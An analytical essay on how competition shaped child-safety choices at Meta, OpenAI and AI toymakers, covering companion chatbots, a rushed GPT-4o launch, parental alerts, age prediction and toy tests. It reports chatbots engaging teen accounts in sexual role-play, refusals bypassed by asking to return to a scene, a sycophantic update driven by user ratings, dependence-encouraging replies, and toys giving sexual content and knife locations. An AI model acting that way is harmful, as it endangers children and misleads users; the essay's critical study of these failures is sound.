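Fear of rivals appears as a motive in the Journal's account of autumn 2024, though not in the messages that Reuters describes. According to the Journal, Zuckerberg scolded managers that autumn for moving too slowly on humanlike chatbots. He wanted to know why the chatbots couldn't draw on a user's profile, send the first message or join a video call, and why they needed such strict guardrails. "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this," he said, according to employees familiar with the remarks.

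The comparison is believable because Zuckerberg had made part of it in public. Mellor (2022), in *Mark Zuckerberg admits he missed a social networking trend*, reported that Zuckerberg admitted he had failed to foresee the kind of video sharing behind TikTok's success. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2023) said Zuckerberg had a habit of copying competitors' products. The article's example was My AI, Snapchat's chatbot.

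Meta disputes this account. Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking", and another spokesman denied to the Journal that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards. The state did choose which messages to file, and Zuckerberg wrote none of those it cited. Subordinates described his views in them, and some of those subordinates had lost the argument over safeguards.

### How pressure works inside the company

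Meta's safety staff could advise but could not stop a launch. When they asked for parental controls, the AI group's leaders could refuse just by citing the chief executive. Even Clegg, one of the company's most senior people, could only object.

Loosening the rules was also much easier than tightening them. Meta relaxed the limits in 2023 in response to a single rebuke from Zuckerberg. Safety staff later gave up on removing romance altogether and asked only that characters not pose as minors and that underage users be barred from sexual role-play. Zuckerberg at first vetoed even a proposal to restrict companionship chatbots to older teenagers. He agreed in late 2024 to bar registered teen accounts from user-created chatbots, after a long campaign that drew in more senior executives.

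Meta also made the safety team's job harder by releasing its companions in early 2024, while Sinha and Davis were still objecting. A limit added after launch takes away something people already use, and the loss shows up in the usage figures.

Those figures matter a great deal at Meta. *Zuckerberg confronted with Meta files on teen use in social-media trial* (Dinzeo, 2026) reports that lawyers at a February 2026 trial over social media addiction confronted Zuckerberg with internal files on his drive to increase the time that children and teenagers spent on Instagram and Facebook. By contrast, in a 2020 chat quoted by Fortune (2024), an employee who was asked what Meta was doing about adults grooming children answered that child safety was "an explicit non-goal this half". Meta replied that it had worked on such issues for a decade.

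In company planning, a non-goal is work that a team has decided not to take on for now. Harmful features can stay in place without anyone wanting children to come to harm, because a team that drops an engaging feature misses its target, and the harm it prevents doesn't count towards any target. These documents concern social media. The chatbot team may have had different goals, but it answered to the same chief executive.

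Executives who make the decisions may also not hear about the dangers. MLex (2026) reports that jurors in another trial saw a 2023 chat in which Instagram employees complained that company lawyers were redacting information about teenagers' safety before it went to executives, to reduce the risk of litigation. If lawyers respond to the threat of lawsuits by hiding the danger from executives, the executives will underestimate *d*, the expected cost of keeping a feature, and the threat will restrain them less.

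Parents knew even less. Meta's guide for them described its AI tools as "available to everyone" and did not mention companionship or romance. Families could hardly reward a competitor for being more careful than Meta if they did not know about the difference.

### Later limits on teenagers' use

The ban that Zuckerberg approved in late 2024 did not cover Meta AI, the company's main assistant. When Journal reporters began testing it in January 2025, Meta AI engaged in sexual role-play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. It often refused at first, but the reporters regularly got past the refusals by asking it to return to the previous scene. If Zuckerberg had ordered a block on explicit conversations with younger teenagers, it was not working in Meta AI.

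Meta called the tests manipulative and the scenario "hypothetical". But one of its employees had written that the AI would break its rules "within a few prompts" even after a user gave their age as 13. NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* reports that in Meta's internal tests, chatbots violated content policies up to 67% of the time. The 67% figure is a worst case, reportedly for an unreleased product, and tests are meant to find such failures, but it does show that Meta had measured the problem.

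Meta then tightened access in steps. By the time the Journal published its findings in April 2025, Meta AI no longer offered sexual role-play to accounts registered to minors. Meta's written rules still allowed romantic conversations with children for another four months, until Reuters asked about this. By late October, Meta had announced controls that would let parents block AI characters.

On 23 January 2026, Meta said it would suspend access to AI characters for everyone under 18 worldwide "in the coming weeks". Rallies' *Meta to Suspend Teen AI Character Access Globally* reports that the suspension covered users who gave an age under 18 and users flagged by Meta's age-prediction technology. Meta planned to bring the characters back with parental controls built in.

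Teenagers kept access to the general assistant, and most of the year's other changes concerned supervision. In April Meta began letting parents see the topics their teenagers raised with AI in its apps. In July it said it would alert parents if a teenager's chats suggested a risk of suicide (ABC News, *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide*, 2026). On 5 October it extended supervision to the separate Meta AI app. Parents can see a week's topics but not the conversations, and can choose a stricter content setting (Hutchinson, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, 2026). MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026) describes these tools as global.

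The suspension is a much stronger measure than the supervision tools, which work only if a parent turns them on. At the trial that MLex covered, the states argued that Meta knew only a small share of Instagram's teenagers had adopted its safety tools. But the suspension still leaves teenagers with the assistant, which runs on the same technology as the characters and played romantic roles in 2025. Their protection therefore depends on how reliably the assistant now refuses such roles.

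### Did rivals force the choice?

The case that competition shaped Meta's rules rests on what the company expected in the future, because romantic role-play with teenagers cannot have mattered to its current revenue. In 2025 Meta took in about as much every seven hours as all companion apps earned on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026. But Zuckerberg thought AI companions would be the future of social media. Axios' *In Meta's AI future, your friends are bots* (2025) describes interviews in which he argued that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants many more. Snapchat and TikTok, the two missed opportunities he named, had both won over young people first. If he expected AI companions to spread the same way, he would have thought that losing teenagers meant losing the next social network.

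This fear explains Meta's hurry, and probably the general loosening of its guardrails, but not why the company resisted limits that applied only to minors. Meta could have raced to build companions for adults while keeping teenagers out of romantic role-play, as its safety staff proposed. Product staff had tried to steer users towards homework and holiday planning and found that they mostly wanted companionship. A more restricted version would therefore probably have reduced teenage use somewhat, but Meta could easily have absorbed the loss.

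The Journal described Meta as "unique among its top peers" in allowing a full range of social interaction, including romantic role-play. The companies that went further were mostly start-ups. In the earlier example, a firm whose rival has already dropped a feature still gains by keeping it, unless its legal costs are high. That firm is competing, but its rival isn't forcing it to keep the feature. Meta's position in 2024 looks closer to this than to that of a company forced to keep a feature because less careful rivals offer it.

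Legal pressure also explains the timing of the January suspension better than a change in the competition does. Meta stopped offering characters to teenagers while hundreds of companion apps remained available. Character.AI had ended open-ended chat for minors two months earlier, which may have made the decision easier, but Meta also faced one trial within days and New Mexico's on 2 February.

Meta has since made the displacement argument about social media. Its spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that New Mexico was focusing on one platform and ignoring "hundreds of other apps". In August 2026, while another trial was under way, Meta agreed with 52 attorneys general to limit teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram. In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same limits, arguing that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to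 another".

Under the agreement, Meta will pay the states about $12.7 billion over ten years whatever its rivals do. It owes another $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and each pay a matching amount. Meta (2026) told investors that if this happens, its default daily limit for teenagers would fall from two hours across both apps to one hour per app, and the overnight block would lengthen.

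A company might accept a higher bill because it wants its rivals bound, or it could set a price they are unlikely to pay so that it can keep the $5.3 billion and blame them for the weaker limits. Either way, the terms Meta listed cover scrolling, notifications and sleep, but not chatbots. The binding limit on romantic chatbots came from the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), which barred them for minors in that state. The judge declined to restrict infinite scroll on Meta alone, partly because of the competitive damage, but raised no such concern about romantic chatbots.

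## ChatGPT: launch deadlines and parental controls

Competition can also make a company hurry. ChatGPT is the chatbot young Americans use most, and the best-known claim that rivalry made it less safe is about a launch date rather than a feature for teenagers.

### A launch one day ahead of Google

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, claiming that ChatGPT had isolated him and given him guidance on ending his life, according to Quartz's *ChatGPT has come to its YouTube moment*. Part of their complaint concerns GPT-4o, the model he used, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024.

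The Raines allege that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later that year. When its chief executive, Sam Altman, learned that Google would present its new Gemini model on 14 May, he allegedly moved the launch to the day before. The parents say this squeezed months of safety testing into one week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time.

Journalists had described the rush long before the family sued. In July 2024 The Washington Post, in *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test*, reported that staff had about a week to test the model before the launch date, and that the company had sent out invitations to the launch party before it knew the results. That September The Wall Street Journal reported that executives wanted to get ahead of Google's conference, and that safety staff worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check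 their results. These reports support the family's claims about the short testing period and the wish to beat Google, though both newspapers relied heavily on unnamed insiders. There is less evidence for the claim about Altman's personal role.

OpenAI told the Post that it had not cut corners on safety, but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams. In its answer to the lawsuit in November 2025, it denied causing Adam's death. It argued that he had broken its terms of use and got around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. These arguments address the cause of his death and leave open whether the company tested the model properly.

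The allegation is weak in linking the rushed tests to the harm. The tests the Post described covered catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. More weeks of the same tests would not have shown how GPT-4o behaves when a teenager confides in it for months. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can weaken in long ones. Extra time would have helped only if someone had used it to test long conversations.

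Competition explains the launch date well, but the stakes were smaller than in the earlier example, where the earnings of a firm that held back fell from 10 to 4. ChatGPT was already the most popular chatbot, so launching in June would mainly have meant less press coverage for OpenAI. The incentives are still similar, because each company gains by going first, though both would have more time for testing if neither rushed.

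### The update that agreed too much

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulses. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. Adam Raine had died two weeks before the release, so this version played no part in his death.

OpenAI explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models towards answers that score well. The score combines several signals, and for this update OpenAI had added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, the new signal weakened the one that had kept flattery in check. Rewarding what users liked was enough to make ChatGPT more flattering, without anyone at OpenAI having to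 decide that it should be.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard tests looked good and users in a trial preferred the new version. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update and later said that doing so was the wrong decision.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries gave a more commercial account in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, published in The New York Times in November 2025. They reported that users who tried the agreeable version were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. They also reported that Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, wrote to staff in October 2025 that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

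This supports Bernstein's argument more directly than anything in the Meta messages, because a manager linked making the product safer to making it less appealing, and linked that loss of appeal to competition from rivals. But it concerns all users, not teenagers in particular. OpenAI also withdrew the April update within days without waiting for a rival to do the same, so it was evidently able to show some restraint on its own.

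### How protection passes to parents

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, the month after the Raines sued. They work only if a family takes several steps.

To use ChatGPT's parental controls, a parent needs a ChatGPT account. Either the parent or the teenager emails the other an invitation to link their accounts, as Consumer Reports explains. The parent can then restrict sensitive content, turn off image generation or memory, and set Quiet Hours, when the teenager cannot use ChatGPT. Vox's *We shouldn’t let kids be friends with ChatGPT* reports that the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, although OpenAI says it will notify the parent.

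Linking also turns on distress alerts. Software scans the teenager's conversations for signs of suicide, self-harm, violence or, since August 2026, disordered eating. OpenAI employees review whatever the software flags and decide whether to alert the parent by email, text message or phone notification. The alert does not include a transcript. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said the company aims to send it within an hour, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. If OpenAI cannot reach a parent in an emergency, it may contact the authorities.

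Age prediction is meant to cover teenagers whose parents do none of this. Since January 2026, a model has estimated each user's age from the age of the account, the hours of use, the topics of conversation and the age the user gave. If the estimate is under 18, ChatGPT applies the teenage settings automatically. An adult misclassified as a teenager can prove their age through an outside verification service. A teenager without a linked parent gets the teenage settings, but no parent receives alerts.

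OpenAI's controls leave part of the work of protecting teenagers to millions of families, who each have to find the controls, set them up and persuade a teenager to accept them. Torney and Radesky write in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that such controls do not help most families on social media, because people don't understand or adopt them. They asked OpenAI how many families had linked accounts, which would show how many teenagers the alerts can protect.

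### Do the alerts arrive?

According to news coverage in late 2026, *Safety Not Found* reported that two of four parents received no warning when a researcher posing as a teenager on a linked account discussed dangerous subjects with ChatGPT. The report is by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group since renamed the Center for Countering Digital Harm.

From 13 to 16 October, the group used four free accounts registered to 13-year-olds in Britain, Ireland, the United States and Canada. Brinsa describes the method most fully in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*. The researchers linked each account to a parent's account at least a day before testing. They then asked ChatGPT the same 30 questions from each account, about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and started a new conversation for each question.

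The British and Irish parents received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm, and the Irish parent later received a second. The American and Canadian parents received none, although the researchers kept checking for at least five days. No parent received a warning about eating disorders or drugs, as Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) also reports.

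The group judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful. Its researchers then spent up to 20 minutes trying to get around the safeguards on each of the other 71 questions and succeeded with 49, bringing the total to 98, or 82%. The 82% figure measures how ChatGPT responds to a determined user and is weak evidence of what an ordinary teenager sees. The researchers counted answers containing dangerous information as harmful even if they included warnings and crisis resources. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and objected that the group does not apply its method consistently across AI products.

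*ChatGPT for Teens*, by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, describes a larger set of tests in the United States. Testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent, and posed as four teenagers in crisis. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All of them contained explicit statements about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and none produced an alert.

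Alerts worked somewhat better on accounts that testers had used for weeks. One account triggered two alerts during 990 prompts in July and August, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. Another triggered two, both within the hour, during 450 prompts sent after OpenAI launched its teenage version. The alerts didn't give the time of the conversation, and the testers received no more of them as they continued to discuss the same subjects.

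The Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on a history of troubling conversations and not on how serious a single one is. The British and Irish results are evidence against this, because those accounts were new and the warnings came quickly. OpenAI told the Institute that alerts work only after accounts have been linked for about three hours. But some of the Institute's accounts that triggered no alert had been linked for longer than that, and so had the American and Canadian ones. With so few accounts, the difference between countries could be due to chance. Reviewers may also have recognised some conversations as tests. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the software missed a conversation or a reviewer decided against an alert.

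A parent who receives no alert cannot assume that nothing is wrong. Faster alerts are possible: the Institute found that mental health apps designed for teenagers called a parent within 15 minutes of a teenager first disclosing similar content. But ChatGPT has far more users, and checking its flagged conversations by hand costs more.

Sending more alerts would not always be safer, however. One of the Institute's fictional teenagers lived with an abusive father and feared what he would do if ChatGPT contacted him. *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (Cha, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 social workers, therapists and other practitioners who work with vulnerable young people. They generally wanted chatbots to lead a child towards human help. The paper also cites evidence that children may withhold sensitive information if nobody can promise confidentiality. A teenager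 who learns that ChatGPT may tell a parent could unlink the account or confide in another chatbot. OpenAI therefore has to balance missed crises against unwanted alerts, and nobody can judge that balance until it publishes how often each occurs.

### Age prediction and the adult mode

Age prediction did worse than the alerts in the Institute's tests. Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and then behaved like much younger users for seven days. They sent about 1,000 prompts about puberty, middle-school homework, locker combinations and lifts from their parents. In some, they said they were 13. ChatGPT repeated this age in its replies but never switched an account to the teenage settings.

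The model may need more than a week to identify a teenager, and these few accounts cannot show how many real teenagers it catches. Robbie Torney, who runs AI assessments at Common Sense Media, told Engadget that OpenAI had published no error rates. The failure is still hard to excuse when users had stated their age in the chat, which seems to have counted for less than the false birth date given at sign-up.

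Weak age estimation has also delayed a feature for adults. Altman announced in October 2025 that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT from that December. OpenAI had not released the feature by August 2026. Torney, recalling news reports from the time, said one reason was that age estimation failed to identify enough teenagers.

OpenAI thus gave up, at least for a while, whatever the feature would have earned from adults, even though companion apps such as Linky already offered erotic content. Holding the feature back did not weaken an existing product, whereas Meta's safety staff had to argue for limits on chatbots already in use. But OpenAI went ahead with age prediction for the teenage settings despite its errors. That is defensible, since a system that identifies some teenagers is better than none, but parents could easily assume that it identifies nearly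 all of them.

### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI grouped its protections for users aged 13 to 17 under one name. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes study tools, break reminders and stronger safeguards that are on by default. The company's updated rules forbid the model from using romantic language, encouraging emotional dependence or implying that it has feelings. These rules address three of the features that draw teenagers to AI companions. They also protect teenagers better than alerts do, because they don't require a parent to act.

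Experts interviewed by Engadget wanted independent tests before recommending the product. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, saw no mechanism to hold OpenAI to its promises and doubted that it had enough staff to review every flagged chat properly. Torney questioned whether the software would flag the right chats, since teenagers in different countries describe distress differently. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, favoured alerts about eating disorders because one of the most effective treatments involves the family. All three saw the requirement that parents link accounts as a weakness. Golin preferred strict default settings that a parent can relax.

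Shortly before the launch, the Institute tested how ChatGPT treated teenagers, and it repeated the same prompts afterwards. Psychiatrists had decided in advance which of the mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. The table shows how ChatGPT answered those 201 prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds with a linked parent.

| Share of answers that | Before launch | After launch |
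|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave a hotline, a professional or another medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The overall share of answers with some resource barely changed, but there were large shifts within topics. The share naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression and rose from 4% to 58% for drugs and alcohol. Before the launch, virtually every answer contained a question, but afterwards only 13% contained one. The earlier questions often checked whether the user was in immediate danger. Many answers still ended with an offer to keep talking. OpenAI had reduced follow-up questions, which can prolong a chat, but this also removed questions that are useful in a crisis.

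Clinicians on the Institute's panel judged much of the advice sound, and ChatGPT refused every explicit request for romantic or sexual role-play. It was less consistent about friendship. When a tester wrote that their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, both before and after the launch, "You don't have to stop talking to me." When a tester asked whether it was cheating on them, it played along, apparently because the message did not look like a request for romance.

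The limits on time and homework were easy to escape. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'*, OpenAI promised a reminder after 90 minutes of use within three hours. Testers saw two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, and none in three-hour sessions split across several chats. Teenagers could get around Quiet Hours by changing the device's time zone.

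During Study Hours, which parents can set, ChatGPT is supposed to guide a student through a problem, but a teenager could turn this off by deleting one word from the message box. Outside Study Hours, ChatGPT suggested its study mode in 91% of homework tests but then completed the assignment in all of them, up from about 80% before the launch. OpenAI says the choice gives teenagers control over how they learn. It also has a competitive reason to offer that choice, because homework is one of the main reasons teenagers use chatbots, and a student who wants only the answer can get it from another chatbot in seconds. A company acting alone would plausibly lose the most young users by restricting homework answers, though OpenAI has not said that this influenced the design.

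The Institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off it for now. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings. The teenage settings may not have caused the differences between the two rounds of tests, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in between. The Institute also did not measure how often its raters agreed. Its page for the assessment discloses funding from industry, including makers of some products the Institute evaluates.

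Even if the rating is right, a teenager who replaces ChatGPT with Replika or Grok is probably worse off, since both did far worse than ChatGPT in the crisis tests by Liao and colleagues. A teenager would probably benefit from talking to a friend or a school counsellor instead of ChatGPT.

### Can a family act alone?

A parent who is unhappy with all this can take the product away. On social media, however, a child who leaves loses touch with friends who stay. Families can then face a collective action problem separate from the one between companies, in which each family would prefer that all the children left but none wants its own child to leave alone.

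Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured this by asking more than 1,000 American college students to choose between deactivating their TikTok or Instagram account for four weeks and various sums of real money. The students knew that the researchers might carry out one of their choices, so exaggerating could lose them a deal they would have liked.

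In the experiment, students first named the payment they would need to leave while everyone else stayed. They then named the payment they would need if the other participants at their university were also being paid to leave. Finally, they said whether they would want to be paid, or would pay, for them and all the other participants to leave together. The researchers told them that this joint deactivation would go ahead if two-thirds of the students at their university signed up.

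| Average among active users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Payment wanted to leave when others were leaving | $40 | $36 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $28 | $10 |

The average TikTok user wanted $59 to quit if others stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone to quit. By this measure, 64% of TikTok users and 48% of Instagram users would have been better off if the platform had not existed. Students without an account would have paid even more for the others to quit, $67 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram. When asked why they stayed, users most often cited fear of missing out.

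The second and third rows reflect different choices. In the second step, the other participants leave TikTok whatever the student does, and the student decides only whether to join them. TikTok is worth less with fewer friends on it but is still entertaining, so students wanted $40 to give it up. In the third step, the student compares a world where everyone has TikTok with one where none of the participants do. Only this comparison includes the discomfort of being left out, which a student can otherwise escape only by joining TikTok.

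To test whether students simply enjoyed expressing disapproval of technology companies, the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, which people use without caring much whether their friends do. Students placed a large positive value on keeping maps and did not want to pay for everyone to give them up. Students may also have doubted that the joint deactivation would happen. On average they gave it about a 45% chance for Instagram, but those who thought it more likely were more eager for everyone to leave. Bursztyn and colleagues published the study in the American Economic Review in 2025 with the same central result.

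Chatbots probably resemble maps more than TikTok in this respect. Teenagers mostly use them in private, and a conversation with ChatGPT does not get worse when a classmate stops using it. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, said "Social media broadcasts to billions, AI whispers to one", according to Khaleej Times' *AI chatbots offer children harm as if it were help* (2026). A child who loses access does not miss out on party invitations or group jokes. The child may miss the chatbot itself, perhaps badly, but would miss it about as much if every other child lost access too.

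Homework is the main exception. If classmates finish essays in ten minutes with ChatGPT and get good marks, a student without it falls behind, so parents who think the tool harms learning may still allow it. Bursztyn and colleagues found a similar pattern among owners of luxury brands, 44% of whom would have preferred a world without them. A school can remove much of this pressure by changing how it sets and marks work, without waiting for any AI company. AI companions could also create social pressure if teenagers start sharing characters or comparing relationships with them, but such pressure is weaker while most use is private.

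The experiment studied adults. A 13-year-old may value being included more than a college student does, and a parent, who would make the decision, may value it less. Asking parents and teenagers the same three questions about ChatGPT would show how far the analogy holds. If they want about as much money to quit by themselves as to quit along with classmates, a family can act without waiting for others.

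A teenager in such a family could still switch to Google's chatbot, Replika or Grok, or open a second ChatGPT account with an adult birth date, and linking accounts on ChatGPT would not cover any of these. Parents have to repeat the work for each product and notice when a new one appears. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Friend or Tool?* argues that this leaves parents managing different systems while teenagers find the least protected one, and calls on AI companies to agree on shared minimum protections. A common rule for TikTok would help families because children want to be where their friends are, but the main benefit of one for chatbots would be that parents no longer had to inspect every product a child might open next.

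## AI toys and the companies that supply their models

OpenAI bars children under 13 from ChatGPT, but it also sells access to its models, including to companies that make talking toys for children as young as three. Most of these toys are stuffed animals or small robots that send a child's words over the internet to a language model and speak its reply. The model supplier, the toymaker, the shop and the parent could each keep a bad toy away from a child, but each can hope that someone else has checked it.

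### Age limits for apps and for toys

Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek set the same minimum age as OpenAI for their own chatbots, according to NBC News' *AI kids' toys talk about sex*. Anthropic requires users of its chatbot, Claude, to be 18, but lets children use versions with added safeguards.

OpenAI's rules for outside developers are about conduct rather than age. They require developers to "keep minors safe" and not expose them to sexual, violent or self-harm content. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025), in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, asked OpenAI how these rules fit with its own age limit. The company replied that it offers developers tools for detecting harmful content and monitors how they use its models. The researchers, from the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund (PIRG), could not tell whether toymakers have to use those tools.

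Google's policy is stricter, since it forbids developers from using its AI in products for minors. But Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that PIRG found at least five toys online that were described as running on Google's Gemini models.

In March 2026, PIRG reported signing up as a developer with five suppliers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the researchers planned to build and whether it was for minors. The researchers then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* (2026) reports that Anthropic's platform was one of the three, so Anthropic didn't stop them by asking. Asking is still worthwhile, because a supplier that knows which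 customers make children's products can check on them later.

Suppliers have little reason to check toys while the public doesn't know whose models are in them. When PIRG tested the Miko 3 robot in 2025, neither its packaging nor its product page named its AI model. Curio, which makes a talking rocket, mentioned OpenAI only in fine print listing companies that might receive a child's data. In January 2026, more than 100 organisations, experts and family members signed a letter, led by Fairplay and PIRG, asking toymakers to be open about their models and testing (Fairplay, 2026).

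Parents have to judge a toy from its listing, which may give conflicting ages. Campaigners found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site in November 2026, and many of the listings promoted a toy for children as young as three but showed an age setting of 16 to 18.

### The FoloToy bear

Murray and colleagues bought four toys for their 2025 tests: Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy; Miko 3; Curio's rocket; and a small robot that could not stay online long enough to test. The researchers asked about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence, first in short exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. They also said they had to leave. They often set the user's age to five, but Kumma had no age setting.

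The toy bear Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default and told researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. Owners could choose another model on a website. When the bear ran on a model from the French company Mistral, it explained step by step how to light a match.

Responses were worse in long conversations. When a researcher mentioned "kink", Kumma, running on GPT-4o, described several kinds and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In other sessions it gave instructions for tying up a partner and brought up, unprompted, sexual role-play between teachers and students and between parents and children.

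Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a child would be unlikely to ask such questions in the same way, and that the toys' answers varied between attempts. Their tests therefore cannot show how often a child would hear any of this. But Curio's rocket refused to discuss weapons even during a long game about Norse warriors, which shows that toymakers can do better. If the rocket also ran on an OpenAI model, which its fine print suggests but does not establish, Curio's own safeguards probably explain why it did better.

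Miko 3 retained almost nothing from one prompt to the next, which made its conversations duller but gave them little chance to drift. Like companion apps, it still encouraged users to keep using it. It rewarded daily play with virtual gems, and when a researcher asked how it would feel if they left, it said it would be "very sad".

PIRG published its findings on 13 November 2025. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) reports that OpenAI suspended FoloToy within about a week for violating its policies. FoloToy stopped selling all its products and announced a safety audit. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reports that the audit took a week, and Kumma was back on sale before the end of the month.

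Reports differ on which model the bear used when it went back on sale. FoloToy said on its website that the bear now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, according to an AFP report in eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*. But Landymore found two versions of OpenAI's new GPT-5.1 among the options on the website where owners choose a model. OpenAI told PIRG the following March that FoloToy's access was still revoked, although FoloToy still advertised GPT-5.1. FoloToy may have advertised the model falsely or, as Landymore speculates, opened a new account under another name.

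Either way, the suspension did not keep the bear off the market. FoloToy itself had paused sales, for less than three weeks. If it did move to Coze, ByteDance gained the customer OpenAI gave up. Switching was especially easy for FoloToy because it had already built Kumma to work with several models.

### Tests in 2026

Common Sense Media tested Miko 3 and two other toys, Grem and Bondu, for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) that January and rated AI toys an "Unacceptable" risk. *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (Klein, 2026) reports that the group advised parents to avoid AI toys for children under five and to use "extreme caution" with them for children aged 6 to 13.

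In November PIRG published tests of seven chatbot toys. The table gives the main results for six of them, as reported in Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) and Giella's *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (2026).

| Toy | Result in PIRG's 2026 tests |
|---|---|
| FoloToy Kumma | Cut off inappropriate conversations, even in longer chats |
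| Miko 3 | Protested less than before when researchers ended a conversation; owners can turn the chatbot off |
| Alilo Smart AI Bunny | Gave sexually explicit answers and said where to find bleach, knives and plastic bags |
| GoLabs AI Panda | Gave sexually explicit answers and a ten-point list of places to find knives |
| Curio Grok rocket | Listened to nearby conversations whenever it was on |
| Ropet Kamomo | Listened whenever it was on; took photos even in a mode meant to prevent this |

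The bunny's and the panda's safeguards weakened as conversations went on, like Kumma's the year before. Kumma's improvement could have come from a different model, better filters or both. Bad publicity probably encouraged it, but the same pressure did not work on Alilo. After PIRG found similar problems with its bunny in 2025, the company promised a "rigorous and detailed review", but the bunny failed again.

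Miko says PIRG credited it with the most consistent safeguards, but Common Sense Media's "Unacceptable" rating also covered Miko's robot. The two groups were partly judging different things. A filter can stop a toy from talking about sex, but Common Sense Media also objected to the attachment that a talking companion may create in a young child, which a toy with perfect filters could still create.

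### Mattel waits

Mattel, which makes Barbie, Hot Wheels and Fisher-Price toys, has far more to lose from one bad conversation than FoloToy does. In 2015 it sold Hello Barbie, a doll that answered children with prewritten lines, but later withdrew it after a backlash over hacking and privacy.

In June 2025 Mattel and OpenAI announced a partnership. They told Fortune (2025) that they planned to announce a first product late that year and that the technology could lead to digital assistants based on Mattel characters or more interactive versions of games such as Uno. In mid-December, a month after the Kumma report, Mattel confirmed to Axios' *Scoop* (2025) that nothing was coming that year. MediaPost reports that the eventual product will be for "older customers and families".

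Fairplay's *Statement on Mattel delaying release of its first toy with OpenAI* (2025) interpreted the delay as a response to campaigners' concerns. MediaPost pointed to the difficulty of advertising such a product during hundreds of lawsuits over technology and self-harm. Both explanations come from outsiders, but both are consistent with Mattel having a high expected cost *d*.

Mattel does not appear to have released a product with OpenAI by early December 2026. The delay has not visibly hurt the company. Zahn (2026), in *Mattel Q3 Sales Climb as Hot Wheels, KPop Demon Hunters Deliver*, reported rising third-quarter sales under a new chief executive. Mattel can wait because it has other toys to sell, such as Hot Wheels, unlike a start-up whose only product is an AI toy.

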